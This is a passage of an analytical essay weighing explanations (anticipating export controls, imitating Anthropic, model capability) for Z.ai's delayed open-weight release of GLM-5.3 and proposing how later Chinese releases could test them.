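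Anticipation is more plausible for Z.ai, which knew that officials were considering controls. A visible safety delay could help persuade them that open releases didn't need a ban. But a company that expected export controls also had a reason to hurry, because it is much harder to restrict a model that people around the world have already downloaded. The October proposal also exempted existing open releases. Anticipation could therefore explain a long delay, a short one or none at all, which makes it difficult to test.

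Z.ai may also have copied Anthropic. It was publicly comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, and a safety delay made the comparison more believable. If Z.ai did copy Anthropic, an American company's voluntary decision affected a Chinese company's release without any regulator's involvement.

Capability explains more than the other main reading because it accounts for both companies and the order in which they acted. But this explanation rests on only two decisions, and Moonshot's choice shows that capability still leaves much to each company's discretion. The next few Chinese models with GLM-5.3's abilities will provide a better test. If their developers also delay releasing the weights while Beijing has no rule requiring it, capability will look like the stronger cause. If they release the weights on the first day, Z.ai's delay will look more like one company's choice.
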